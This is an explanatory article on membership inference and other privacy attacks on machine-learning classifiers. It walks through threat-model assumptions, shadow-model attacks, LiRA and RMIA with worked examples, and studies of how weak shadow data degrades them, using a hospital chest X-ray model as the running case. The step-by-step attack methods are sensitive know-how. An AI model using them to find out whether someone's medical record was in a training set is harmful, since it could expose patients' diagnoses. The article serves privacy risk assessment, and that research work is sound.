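# Testing the assumptions behind attacks on machine learning to judge their practical risk

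## What does an attack on a machine learning model assume?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer gathers training data, such as chest X-rays labeled with doctors' diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's outputs agree with the examples. Many models are classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also return a confidence score for each class, which is a probability such as 0.78 for pneumonia.

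An attack on a model is a procedure for learning something from it, or making it do something, that its owner did not intend. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on such attacks and defences published between 2021 and July 2024. Published attacks assume the attacker has something, such as a copy of the model, a stock of similar data, or thousands of free queries. If the attacker lacks one of these, the attack may get weaker or stop working.

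Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own patients' chest X-rays and lets outside doctors use it through a website. An outsider with a copy of one patient's X-ray could upload it and use the confidence score to guess whether the image was in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. The gap tends to widen with overfitting, where a model does much better, or is much more confident, on its training data than on new data.

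The harm a correct answer would do to the patient depends on who else was in the training data. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a similar case in which a model predicts when hospital patients will go home. Finding someone in its training data would show that the person had visited one of the hospitals during the collection period, but would reveal nothing from the record itself. Knolle and colleagues give a more serious example, a model that predicts from blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. It was trained on cancer patients, so finding someone in its training data would reveal that the person had been diagnosed with cancer.

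### Black-box and white-box access

The outsider at the hospital's website has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can read its parameters. According to the ICO guidance, a company that only answers queries over the internet faces black-box attacks, while one that gives customers the whole model to run locally faces white-box attacks too. White-box access can also follow a data breach, or come from reverse-engineering a model inside a phone app, as Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *ML-DOCTOR*.

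The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are both used loosely. With black-box access to the hospital model, an attacker might see a full list of probabilities or only the word "pneumonia", or might be locked out after a hundred queries. The formal definitions in *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) allow for each of these variants. Liu and colleagues note that most black-box papers also let the attacker know the target model's architecture, meaning the type and layout of the network. Vassilev and colleagues would call that gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues also include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, whereas the ICO guidance leaves it out. Readers therefore need to check the experimental set-up to find out what knowledge and access an attacker had.

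The extra access may not help much with membership inference, which is what the hospital outsider is attempting. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the best attack depends mainly on the model's loss, a measure of its error on a record. An attacker who knows the right label can compute the loss from the confidence scores alone. Liu and colleagues found that white-box attackers did better in most of their comparisons, but even for them the loss was the strongest signal.

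### Six kinds of attack

Three of the attacks are used to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the target model's training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record, perhaps a patient's age and medications, and uses the model to infer a missing field such as HIV status. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the training records themselves. A related method, model inversion, usually produces a typical example of a class rather than a particular person's record.

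Papers use these names inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use "attribute inference" to mean predicting a trait unrelated to the model's task, such as a person's race from the internal representation that an age-guessing model forms of their photo. A result about attribute inference in this sense does not carry over to other attacks with the same name.

In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the model learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues cite spammers who sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

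### What goes into a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates knowledge (what the attacker can see) from capability (what the attacker can alter). Poisoning the hospital model requires the ability to change training X-rays or their labels, while membership inference requires only the ability to submit an X-ray and read the answer. The attacker's goals are the standard ones of computer security: to make a system useless (availability), to make it give particular wrong answers (integrity), or to learn its secrets (confidentiality). Grosse and colleagues would add cost, on the grounds that nobody mounts an attack that costs more than it brings in.

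The risk an attack measures also depends on who picks the target record. Salem and colleagues observe that drawing records at random measures the risk to an average person, while letting the attacker choose measures the worst case. The attacker would choose an outlier, such as a very unusual X-ray, because a model is unlikely to classify it correctly unless that X-ray was in its training data.

The conditions behind an attack fall into five groups: data, access, knowledge of the architecture, compute, and the state of the target. A tester can relax each group separately.

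These attacks usually assume that the attacker has more data than the patient's X-ray. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal game in which the attacker receives the record, its correct label, and the ability to draw fresh samples from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, those samples come from a shadow dataset, which is auxiliary data that resembles the target's training data and is used to train imitations of the target (shadow models). Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) considers it reasonable to assume access to same-distribution data because so much data is public. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes everything such attacks rely on, taken together, as rarely available in practice. How realistic the assumption is probably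 depends on the target. Large public collections of chest X-rays exist, but an attacker would find it much harder to get a substitute for one clinic's records of a rare disease.

Assumptions about access cover whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access, what form the model's answers take and how many queries the attacker can make. An attacker who is assumed to know the architecture is often assumed to know the training recipe too. In the standard set-up that *ImpMIA* describes, the attacker knows the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) and the number of passes over the data. The attacker also knows what share of the candidate records are in the training set, often exactly half. The paper drops these assumptions one at a time, then all together.

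The amount of compute an attacker is assumed to have varies widely between studies. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) grants the attacker 256 shadow models and still calls that attacker realistic, because the attacker has to set the cut-off between "member" and "non-member" using shadow models alone. Attacks on small models don't always need much compute. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, with 200 target models for each of several datasets, would take about 900 hours on one A100 processor.

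The target model's state is the easiest condition to miss, because it concerns the victim rather than the attacker. Liu and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers as targets, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Their accuracy on new images ranged from about 52% to 92%, which left a gap of up to 48 points. Carlini and colleagues used standard methods to limit overfitting in their running example, which got 92% of new images right, 8 points below its training accuracy. A membership attack has much more information for telling training images from new ones when the gap is 48 points than when it is 8.

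### The ML-Doctor grid

Liu and colleagues arranged their threat models in a grid, called the ML-Doctor grid here after their testing software. The grid crosses two kinds of model access with three kinds of auxiliary data, and each cell lists the attacks they ran under that combination.

| Auxiliary data | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training set | Membership inference, model extraction | Membership inference, attribute inference |
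| Shadow dataset | Membership inference, model extraction | Membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion |
| None | Not tested | Model inversion |

An attacker with part of the training set can learn directly from how the target model responds to those examples, without training a shadow model. A white-box attacker with no data can still attempt model inversion, which starts from random noise and uses the model's parameters to adjust it until the model assigns it to the chosen class with near certainty.

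Liu and colleagues left the cell for black-box access with no data empty because they judged this combination "unlikely to yield successful attacks", not because they tested it. In membership inference, an outsider who gets 78% from the hospital model can't interpret that number without some idea of what the model returns for similar patients who were not in the training data. The researchers knew of a black-box version of model inversion but left it out because it performed worse. They also mention that an attacker might use the model to synthesise a shadow dataset, which would move the attacker from the bottom row to the middle one.

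*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) still uses the grid's categories, and describes black-box access with a shadow dataset as the most prevalent scenario. But Liu and colleagues tested the middle row under conditions that favored the attacker. They split each image collection at random into four equal parts, trained the target on one and gave the attacker others as shadow data, so the shadow data differed from the training data only by chance. A hospital's rivals or patients, for example, do not hold a random quarter of its archive.

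Some moves within the grid made little difference. Attribute inference against one face classifier scored 0.719 with part of the real training set and 0.726 with shadow data. The target mattered far more. For black-box membership inference with a shadow dataset, accuracy against one network design rose by 68.4% when the training images changed from simple grey pictures of clothing to varied colour photographs, on which the network overfitted badly. Model extraction did worse on the colour photographs, where the copy agreed with the target on only 52% of images, compared with 93% for clothing. A badly overfitted model can therefore be vulnerable to one attack and hard to copy with another, but the grid has no axis for overfitting.

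### How researchers score an attack

A membership attack usually gives each record a score, and the attacker flags every record whose score passes a cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose the outsider tries the hospital model on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with a strict cut-off and then a loose one. The counts are invented:

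| Cut-off | Members flagged (of 1,000) | Non-members flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 10 | 6% | 1% |
| Loose | 600 | 450 | 60% | 45% |

The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR for every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Joining the two points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.59.

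That figure doesn't show what an attacker would care about. At the strict cut-off, a member is six times as likely as a non-member to be flagged, but at the loose one a member is only a third more likely. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone.

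They found the same problem in a simple real attack that flags any record with a low loss. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. Even that does not measure how often a flag is correct, which also depends on how many of the people under consideration were members.

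### The hospital case under different assumptions

Knolle and colleagues measured membership inference on medical data under several sets of assumptions, with widely different results. For their strongest test, they trained 200 target models per dataset on random subsets of the patients, then compared each record's confidence scores between models that had trained on it and models that had not. The attacks looked close to guessing across whole datasets but were nearly perfect for a few patients. Model size mattered a great deal. On a set of skin images, no record reached an AUC of 0.95 against the smallest network, while about one in ten did against a much larger one. The test shows how exposed each patient could be to a very well-resourced attacker, but an outsider could not repeat it on a private archive because it requires access to the archive itself.

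They also tested a setting closer to the outsider's position, targeting two publicly available chest X-ray models, each trained on a different American hospital's images. The attacker had no access to the training data for building imitations and trained no models, instead using one existing model trained on a third collection. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for one target and 0.65 for the other. For each target, the non-members were the other hospital's patients, so part of the score may reflect differences between the two hospitals' images. The researchers say these figures are not directly comparable with those from standard tests, and that a real attacker would face the same kind of mismatch.

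In both tests, the attacker still has the patient's X-ray. Knolle and colleagues also tested attacks using only part of a patient's emergency-department record, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. These attacks were generally less successful, though some patients remained highly exposed.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, varied the same assumption to study a different question, whether a model that generates medical histories would reveal a sensitive diagnosis. Given only a patient's demographics, the model did not produce any diagnosis often enough to pass their cut-off. Given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, it flagged 202 people for mental health conditions, about 72% of them correctly. Some of its predictions are ordinary medical inference rather than memory. In one case,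 it predicted HIV for a patient whose record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. An attacker may also need an earlier breach to get 50 codes from someone's medical record.

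## How does an attack use a shadow dataset?

Suppose the hospital's classifier returns 99% for pneumonia on one patient's X-ray, and pneumonia is the right answer. The model may be this confident because it trained on the image, or because the pneumonia is obvious, in which case any decent classifier would be about as confident. To find out which, the outsider trains shadow models on other X-rays and checks how confident they are about the patient's image.

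To measure how much records differ in this respect, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then compared each image's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. Some images had a low loss either way, and some had a high loss either way. Others had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, which makes it easy to tell whether a model trained on them.

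A single loss cut-off cannot work for all of these images. Easy non-members have losses as low as members do, so the simple loss attack did no better than guessing on the images with the lowest losses. It labeled the 1% of images with the highest losses as non-members and was right every time. The attack was therefore good at showing that an image was not in the training data, which is of little use to someone trying to expose a patient.

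### The first shadow-model attack

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models as a way to turn membership inference into an ordinary classification problem. Their attacker trains a second classifier, the attack model, which takes the target's output for a record and answers "in" or "out". Training it requires examples with known answers. The attacker doesn't know which records the target trained on, but does know this for models they trained themselves. The procedure has five steps:

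1. The attacker splits the shadow dataset, drawing a training set and a separate test set of the same size for each shadow model. The sets for different shadow models may overlap.
2. They train each shadow model the way the owner trained the target. If the target came from a commercial training service, they can use the same service without knowing how it works inside.
3. They query each shadow model with its own training set and label the outputs "in", then query it with its test set and label those outputs "out".
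4. They sort the labeled outputs by the record's true class and train one attack model per class, because a model's probabilities look different for different classes.
5. They query the target with the record they care about and pass its list of probabilities to the attack model for that record's class.

The researchers trained between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. They kept the shadow data separate from the target's training data but drew both at random from one collection, so the two differed only by chance. (They also tried shadow data that the attacker had synthesised or that contained errors, which later sections take up.)

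Their best-known results are for models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services trained on 10,000 shopping records to sort customers into 100 purchasing styles. Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. The attack's median precision across classes was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration. Against a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, overall precision was about 66%, but it exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted.

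Most of these targets were badly overfitted. Google's shopping model got 99.9% of its training records right but only 66% of new ones. A model that predicted income from census records was about 84% to 85% accurate on both training and new data, and the attack's precision against it fell to 50.3%. The number of classes also mattered. When the same kind of shopping records were sorted into two styles instead of 100, precision was 50.5%. Overfitting did not fully explain the leakage, since one Amazon model had a wider accuracy gap than Google's but leaked less.

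The attack also raised many false alarms. Against a model trained on check-ins around Bangkok, it flagged 98% of members with a precision of 68%, so it also flagged nearly half of the non-members. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the method with 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified only 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attack model applies one rule to every record in a class, so it treats an obvious case of pneumonia the same way as a doubtful one.

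### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues designed to fix this, makes a separate comparison for every record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the patient's X-ray in the training data ("in" models) and others without it ("out" models). The two groups' scores show what to expect if the patient is a member and if they are not. The attacker then checks which group the target model's score for the X-ray fits better.

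The score starts from *p*, the model's confidence in the correct label, and stretches it with a formula:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The stretching turns a confidence of 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2, 99% into 4.6 and 99.9% into 6.9. Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the stretched scores for one record across many models roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A mean μ and a standard deviation σ fully describe a normal distribution, so the attacker must estimate four numbers for each record, two from the "in" models and two from the "out" models.

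If *s* is the target's score for the record, the attack computes the likelihood ratio:

Λ = (height of the "in" curve at s) / (height of the "out" curve at s)

A ratio above 1 favors membership, and the attacker flags the record as a member if the ratio passes a chosen cut-off. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that, at any given FPR, no test catches more members than a cut-off on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it replaces the whole model with a single score and estimates both curves from shadow models.

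Carlini and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The plain loss attack identified no members. Using a separate cut-off for each image raised the TPR to 1.7%, the stretched score raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target with flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, which the model had also seen during training, raised it to 8.4%. The full attack reached 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

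### A worked example

Suppose the attacker has good shadow data for the patient's X-ray. The "out" models give it a mean score of 2 (a confidence of about 88%) and the "in" models a mean of 5 (about 99.3%), both with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives 4.5, or about 98.9%. When the standard deviations are equal, the ratio simplifies to:

log Λ = [(s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)²] / 2σ²

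This gives (6.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 3, and e³ is about 20, so the target's score is about 20 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it was not.

Now suppose the attacker's collection contains far more X-rays like this patient's than the hospital's does. The image is then easy for the shadow models to classify even when they have not trained on it, so the "out" mean rises to 4 and the "in" mean to 6. The hospital's model still gives 4.5.

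| | Good shadow data | Poor shadow data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean "out" score | 2 | 4 |
| Mean "in" score | 5 | 6 |
| Height of the "out" curve at 4.5 | 0.018 | 0.352 |
| Height of the "in" curve at 4.5 | 0.352 | 0.130 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 20 | about 0.37 |

The ratio has dropped below 1, so the attacker now concludes that the patient was probably not in the training data. With equal standard deviations, the verdict changes at the midpoint between the two means, which has moved from 3.5, below the target's score, to 5, above it. Errors in the standard deviations also matter. If the attacker had the original means right but estimated both standard deviations as 2 instead of 1, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 2.

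Even a correct ratio of 20 implies a 95% chance of membership only if the attacker started from even odds, and the base rate is usually much lower.

### Online and offline attacks

The version with both "in" and "out" models is called online LiRA. The attacker has to know the target record before training the shadow models, because half of them must be trained on it. In offline LiRA, the attacker trains only "out" models, in advance, and can then test any record. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) call the two versions "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" instead, because computer scientists usually call an algorithm "online" when it handles requests as they arrive.

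An attacker without "in" models cannot compute the ratio, so offline LiRA measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the worked example, an attacker with good shadow data estimates that a non-member would score 4.5 or higher only 0.6% of the time, which is strong evidence of membership. With poor shadow data, the estimate is 31%, which is hardly evidence of membership.

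Researchers disagree about how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. Carlini and colleagues reported that, at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% below the online attack's. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code and got a far weaker offline attack. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, against 0.72 for online LiRA, and they cite two other groups who had found the same discrepancy. The disagreement matters for judging practical risk because an outsider who wants to check many people as their records turn up would need the offline version.

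### The cost of LiRA

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Each record appeared in the training sets of half the shadow models, so one batch provided both "in" and "out" scores for every record in the collection. This saves a researcher testing 50,000 records a great deal of training, but an attacker interested in one patient still has to train the whole batch.

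Estimates of the computing time vary with the code and hardware. Du and colleagues needed 5.8 hours on eight A100 processors for CIFAR-10, or about 47 processor-hours. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) estimates that a run of the original code takes around six days on one A100. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so imitating a medical model would probably take more computing time per shadow model.

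An attacker can train fewer models, but the attack gets worse quickly below about 64. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) traces this to the standard deviations, which are unreliable when the attacker has only a few scores per record. Carlini and colleagues suggest using one standard deviation for all records in that case, but with 1,024 shadow models this lowered the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9%. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that LiRA depended heavily on the number of shadow models up to 64, in tests on targets fine-tuned from models already trained on other data.

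The time needed to train shadow models also affects how researchers compare attacks. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* notes that many studies save time by running LiRA with only 64 or 128 shadow models, then report that a new method beats it. Using fewer shadow models weakens LiRA, which may explain some of the reported gains.

### RMIA: fewer models, more comparison records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for attackers who can train only a few shadow models. RMIA compares the target model's output on the patient's X-ray with its outputs on many other X-rays.

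The attacker first computes a ratio for the patient's X-ray: the target's confidence in the correct label, divided by the confidence that a typical model would have. If only "out" models are available, their average is too low to stand for a typical model, because about half of all such models would have trained on the image. RMIA corrects for this with a scaling factor *a*:

typical confidence = ½ × [(1 + a) × average "out" confidence + (1 − a)]

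The researchers set *a* to 0.3 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the same value works for the hospital's model and the "out" models average 50% confidence on the patient's X-ray. The typical confidence is then 67.5%, and if the target model's confidence is 95%, the ratio is about 1.41. For an obvious case, where the "out" models average 98% and the target model's confidence is 99%, the ratio is very close to 1.

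The attacker then computes the same kind of ratio for a large set of comparison records drawn from the same population as the training data. The patient's final score is the share of comparison records whose ratio is lower than the patient's by at least a chosen factor, γ. If γ is 1 and the patient's ratio of 1.41 is higher than the ratios of 980 out of 1,000 comparison X-rays, the score is 0.98. With γ at 1, the cut-off also indicates the expected false-positive rate, so flagging every record that scores at least 0.98 should wrongly flag about 2% of non-members. The researchers set γ to 2 in their experiments, which worked slightly better at strict cut-offs.

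RMIA needs fewer shadow models because it uses them only to estimate an average for each record, which a few models can do much more accurately than they can estimate a standard deviation. It uses the comparison records to estimate how large the ratio usually gets on this particular target. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* treats LiRA and RMIA as two ends of one family of likelihood-ratio tests. LiRA estimates everything separately for each record, while RMIA shares information across records.

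The saving is clear in the results for offline attacks on CIFAR-10, where every shadow model is an "out" model for the record under test:

| Shadow models | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.2% | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.9% | 0.55 | 1.0% |
| 127 | 0.72 | 4.2% | 0.55 | 1.4% |

RMIA gets close to its best AUC with only one shadow model. But its TPR at the strict cut-off more than triples when the number of shadow models rises from one to 127, so an attacker who wants to identify people with confidence still gains from training more of them.

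RMIA also needs many comparison records. In a test of the online version, the AUC was 0.59 with 25 records, 0.68 with 2,500 and 0.69 with 25,000. By default, the experiments used all of the target's non-members for comparison. A real attacker would not have a list of those, but most records drawn from a large population would be non-members.

It is less clear which attack is stronger when there are many shadow models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that online RMIA beat online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 254 models, with a TPR of 4.3% against 3.4% at an FPR of 0.01%. Du and colleagues found the opposite at an FPR of 0.1%, with a TPR of 8.5% for LiRA and 5.2% for RMIA. The deep transfer learning comparison found that RMIA was steadier as the number of models changed but never better than LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* interprets earlier results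 as favoring LiRA above 128 shadow models. LiRA looks like the better choice for a tester with a lot of compute, and RMIA for an attacker with little. The offline results of Du and colleagues mostly fit this: RMIA beat LiRA on CIFAR-10 by 2.6% to 0.8%, although LiRA was ahead on CIFAR-100.

### Using similar records in place of missing models

Du and colleagues estimate the target record's missing "in" scores without training new models. They search the shadow data for the ten images most similar to the record. Some of the shadow models were trained on those images, so the attacker can substitute the images' "in" scores for the record's and compute a LiRA-style ratio. On CIFAR-10, this identified 3.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 2.6% for offline RMIA.

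*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses no shadow models. Instead, the attacker queries the target itself with images similar to the patient's and uses their scores to estimate the "out" curve. These images must be similar enough to the patient's X-ray to be about as difficult, but not so similar that the target's memorization of that X-ray raises their scores too. The attacker saves the computation needed to train shadow models but still needs auxiliary data, either real images from the same population or convincing ones from an image generator.

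A different approach, quantile regression, uses population data to predict a separate cut-off for each record, also without imitating the target. The next section covers it.

### What each attack needs from the shadow data

All of the shadow-model attacks above need records in the same format as the target's training data, with correct labels. They also need a lot of them. Shokri and colleagues gave each shadow model a training set as large as the target's, plus a test set of the same size, which for the shopping data meant 20,000 records per shadow model. Beyond that, the attacks use the data to estimate different things:

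| Attack | What the attacker estimates from the shadow data | How many shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | How outputs for members and non-members differ within each class | 10 to 100 in the original tests |
| Online LiRA | The mean and spread of this record's "in" and "out" scores | 256 in most of the original tests, half of them trained on the record |
| Offline LiRA | The mean and spread of this record's "out" scores | 128 in most of the original tests |
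| Offline RMIA | This record's average "out" confidence, and the usual ratio for comparison records | As few as 1 |

The first attack can tolerate shadow data that misrepresents one patient, as long as the general pattern for the class is right. LiRA needs this particular X-ray to be about as hard for the shadow models to classify as it would be for the hospital's model. RMIA has a similar requirement for the patient's X-ray, and its comparison records must also be typical of people who were not in the training data. If those records come from a different hospital, the hospital's model may be less confident about all of them, and the patient's X-ray could score higher than most of them even if it was not in the training data.

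## What happens when the shadow data is small, different or incomplete?

An attacker whose X-rays differ from the hospital's can reach the wrong conclusion about a patient, as in the worked example above. To measure how much this matters in general, a researcher trains one target model and attacks it repeatedly, making one property of the shadow data worse each time. If the attack's success barely changes, the attack does not depend on that property. If success falls to the level of guessing, an attacker whose data lacks that property gains nothing from the attack.

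Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test, and its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Researchers should compare the results with this baseline and with an attack that needs no shadow data, such as assuming that every record the target model classifies correctly was in its training data, because an attacker with bad shadow data could switch to that attack.

### Smaller and noisier shadow data

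Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, ran an early version of this experiment on CIFAR-10 and three sets of shopping records. They used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for the target, shadow and attack models. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then added random noise between 0 and σ, raising σ gradually from 0 to 1. Noise in the shadow data hardly affected the attack on shopping records and slightly reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same noise weakened the attack much more when they added it to the record under test. This suggests that the hospital outsider needs an accurate copy of the patient's X-ray more than a clean shadow dataset.

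The noise test was probably too easy for the shopping records. Each feature is 1 if the customer bought a product and 0 if not. Unless the researchers capped the noisy values at 1, every noisy 0 stayed below every noisy 1, so a shadow model could still tell them apart. Random noise also affects all records alike, while another hospital's X-rays would differ systematically, for example in the patients' ages or the make of the scanner.

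On CIFAR-10 and on shopping records with 50 customer styles, the attack kept improving as the shadow dataset grew. With 20 styles it leveled off at around 700 records, and with 10 styles it improved, then got worse, and settled by 1,000. Truex and colleagues advised attackers to spend their effort collecting more records instead of perfecting the ones they have.

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested how the size of the shadow dataset affects attacks on neural networks. They were studying how much privacy a phone gains from hardware that hides a model's parameters, leaving attackers with only black-box access. Earlier work had assumed a shadow dataset as large as the training set. They thought this might be unrealistic, so they also tried a quarter and an eighth of that size. The table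 gives the black-box attacker's success rate for two networks, the older AlexNet and the larger ResNet18. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, sorted here into 32 classes.

| Target | Same size as training set | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| AlexNet, CelebA | 69.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
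| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 85.8% | 73.3% | 80.9% |

The size of the shadow dataset made almost no difference with ten classes, but with 100 classes the attack's accuracy on AlexNet fell to exactly 50%, which suggests that the attack model produced the same output for every record. A likely reason is that a small shadow dataset spread over 100 classes has too few images of each class to train a useful imitation of the target model.

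The attack on ResNet18 did better with an eighth of the data than with a quarter, so chance must account for some of these differences. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chance by repeating attacks with the same data and different random seeds. At an FPR of 10%, two runs of most attacks had on average less than 40% of their correctly flagged members in common. A reliable curve therefore needs several runs at each point.

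Access to the model's parameters (white-box access) partly made up for the missing data. Against AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Abdollahi and colleagues' white-box attacker scored 84.0% with the full shadow dataset, 83.9% with a quarter of it and 76.9% with an eighth. Losing white-box access lowered the attacker's score by 8 points when shadow data was plentiful and by 34 points when it was cut to a quarter. Testing each condition separately, with everything else in the attacker's favor, would miss this larger drop.

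### Shadow data from a different source

*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the shadow data has to come from the same source as the training data. The targets were networks trained on 10,000 images each. The attack used only the three highest probabilities in the target's output, sorted from high to low, so it still worked when the shadow data had different classes. Against a CIFAR-100 target, it was right 96.0% of the time with other CIFAR-100 images as shadow data, and 95.8% of the time with photographs of 80 kinds of places.

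He and colleagues then built a shadow dataset from the internet. For each of the 100 class names in CIFAR-100, they collected about 550 images from the South Korean portal Naver, then cropped and shrank them to the right size. Attacks using these images were more than 95% accurate, even when the shadow models had a different architecture from the target. Against one ResNet18 target, the attack was 98.3% accurate with internet images and 98.2% with CIFAR-100 images. They concluded that attackers do not need data from the same distribution as the target's training data, and that researchers had underestimated the threat.

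But these targets were extremely overfitted. On average, the CIFAR-100 models classified 100% of their training images correctly and only 32.5% of new ones. An attacker who guessed that every correctly classified image was a member would be right about all the members and wrong about 32.5% of the non-members, which is an accuracy of about 84% on a balanced test. He and colleagues measured 83.8% for that attack. Shadow data could therefore add little. The attack model only had to learn from it that members get near-certain outputs, which is true of badly overfitted models trained on almost any photographs.

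They also attacked targets that overfitted less. Training on flipped and shifted copies of each image, a standard method called data augmentation, cut the best attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 66.9%, and a stronger form cut it to 59.9%. Augmentation also raised the models' accuracy on new images from 69% to about 85%, so a competent developer would probably use it anyway. However, the shadow data in these tests came from the same source as the training data, so the tests don't show whether internet images would work against a target trained with augmentation.

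Wang and colleagues tested shadow data from a different source than the training data, on targets that overfitted less. They used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images of the same ten classes. Normally they shuffled the two together, so the shadow data and the training data had the same mix. For the mismatch test, they trained the target on ImageNet images and gave the attacker only CIFAR-10 images.

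| Attack | AUC, same mix | AUC, mismatch | TPR at 0.1% FPR, same mix | TPR at 0.1% FPR, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Difficulty calibration | 0.623 | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Reference attack | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 0.601 | 0.505 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All four attacks fell to the level of guessing, even though the classes stayed the same and the change therefore seems smaller than the one from CIFAR-100 to photographs of places.

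The attackers may have done worse than they would have with no shadow data. On the shuffled collection, Wang and colleagues' main type of target correctly classified about 80% of its training images and 60% of new ones. If the target in the mismatch test had a similar gap, flagging every correctly classified image as a training image, which requires no shadow data, would have been right about 60% of the time.

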